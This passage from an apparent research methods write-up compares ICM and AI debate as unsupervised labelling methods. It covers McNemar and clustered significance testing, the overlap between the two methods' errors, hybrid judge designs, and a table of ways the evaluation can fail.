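| ICM right | 497 | 84 | 581 (83%) |
| ICM wrong | 56 | 63 | 119 (17%) |
| Total | 553 (79%) | 147 (21%) | 700 |

McNemar's test checks whether 84 and 56 differ by more than chance would explain:

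$$\chi^2 = \frac{(84 - 56)^2}{84 + 56} = 5.6$$

The p-value is about 0.02, so ICM seems to be better. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend this plain version or a variant called the mid-p test. They advise against the exact conditional version and the continuity-corrected version found in many textbooks, because both miss too many real differences. In their example of 161 cancer patients, the p-value is 0.033 with the plain test and 0.053 with the exact one.

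However, the 700 items come from only 175 questions. With a design effect of 1.5, the statistic falls to 5.6/1.5 ≈ 3.7 and the p-value rises to about 0.05, just above the usual threshold. The 95% confidence interval for ICM's lead widens from 0.7–7.3 points to about 0–8 points.

The best estimate is still that ICM leads by four points, but the test was too small to detect a lead of that size reliably. With this much clustering, 700 items give only about a 50% chance of detecting a true four-point lead. The result therefore doesn't show that the methods are equally good. To claim that, the team would need to set limits in advance, such as three points either way, and get a confidence interval that falls entirely within them.

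Dividing by a design effect is only a shortcut. With real data, the team can calculate the standard error from the questions directly. Let $d_{ic}$ be 1 if only ICM is right on claim $i$ of question $c$, −1 if only debate is right, and 0 otherwise. Miller's formula for paired and clustered data is then equivalent to

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i} (d_{ic} - \bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

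where $\bar{d}$ is the average of all the $d_{ic}$, here 0.04. The inner sum treats each question as one unit, so four claims that all go the same way count as one piece of evidence rather than four.

The table also shows that the overlap in the methods' errors limits the benefit of combining them. Both fail on 63 of the 700 items, but would both fail on only about 25 (0.17 × 0.21 × 700) if their errors were independent. Even a perfect rule for choosing between the two labels would therefore reach only 91% accuracy, compared with 96% if the errors were independent.

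A realistic rule would do worse. The methods agree on 560 items, and 89% of those shared labels are correct. On the other 140 items, ICM is right 60% of the time. Always siding with ICM is the same as using ICM alone, which gives 83% accuracy. To do better, the rule needs some other sign of which method is right, such as the judge's confidence. If that sign picked the right label in 75% of disagreements, accuracy would be 86%. Sending all 140 disagreements to an expert could raise accuracy to 91%, but the 63 shared mistakes would remain because the expert would not review them.

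Before drawing conclusions from the overlap, the team should have people check those 63 items without seeing the golden labels, because some of those labels may be wrong. Other items may be hard for any method, or the debaters and the labelling model may share misconceptions. Repeating the debates with a model from another family would help distinguish these explanations. If the overlap then fell towards 25, shared misconceptions would be the likely cause.

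### Hybrid arms

The simplest hybrid shows the judge ICM's label along with the debate, but the judge may just copy the label. In the worked example, a judge who did so would score 83%, four points more than with debate alone, without contributing anything. The hybrid therefore has to beat both ICM alone and debate alone.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) gives a reason to expect copying. When panels of models discussed their answers in its experiments, almost all disagreement disappeared within one round. This happened mostly because the models saw each other's labels and were asked to reconsider, and the arguments added little.

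To measure these effects separately, experimenters should first ask the judge for a verdict based on the debate alone. The judge then reconsiders a random third of the items with no new information, another third after seeing ICM's label, and the rest after seeing the opposite label, presented in the same way. A judge who follows the reversed labels as often as the real ones is copying. Only the items with real labels should count toward the hybrid's score.

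Debate could also come before ICM, with the judge's verdicts replacing the eight random labels ICM normally starts from. Wen and colleagues tried starting from golden labels on TruthfulQA with the smaller Llama. Average accuracy was about the same as with random labels, and results varied slightly less between runs. Starting from debate verdicts would therefore probably make ICM's results more consistent without making them more accurate.

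Another option is to run the cheap bootstrapping method on everything and hold debates only where the base model is unsure. This saves money but won't catch confident mistakes, so a random sample of the confident labels should also go to debate to estimate how many there are.

### How the test can go wrong

Some failures are visible in the labels and transcripts, but others can be detected only with golden labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use, where nobody has golden labels, unsupervised elicitation could fail without anyone noticing.

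| What goes wrong | How it shows | Visible without golden labels? |
|---|---|---|
| ICM's search collapses | Nearly all labels are the same, or runs with different seeds disagree widely | Yes |
| The prompt confuses the base model | The likeliest next words are numbers instead of "True" or "False" | Yes |
| A method counts answers instead of checking them | Its labels almost always match a majority vote | Yes |
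| The judge favours one speaking position | Verdicts change when the debaters swap places | Yes |
| The judge invents objections | It rejects solutions that both the proposer and the critic call correct | Yes |
| The judge model can't handle long transcripts | More verdicts are missing in debate than in the other arms | Yes |
| The critic has nothing to add | The judge alone is as accurate as the critic | No |
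| The rule or prompt leaks the labels | An unsupervised method succeeds on a task it should find impossible, such as the sun poems | No |
| The golden labels are wrong | Careful readers side with the methods on many of their shared "errors" | No |
| The model remembers the benchmark | Accuracy falls on similar problems written after its training ended | No |
| Someone tuned a method on the test items | Accuracy falls on a new dataset | No |

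In some of the debates run by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer and critic agreed on a correct program, but the judge made up a counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake, and rejected the program. The researchers also tried a small Qwen judge, which often got stuck repeating itself, and left out its results.

A final run on a new dataset is the best protection against tuning on the test items. The team should keep the prompts and settings unchanged, and change the consistency rule only if the new task requires it. If ICM leads by four points on the first dataset and trails by three on the second, the result depends on the task, and averaging the two would hide that.
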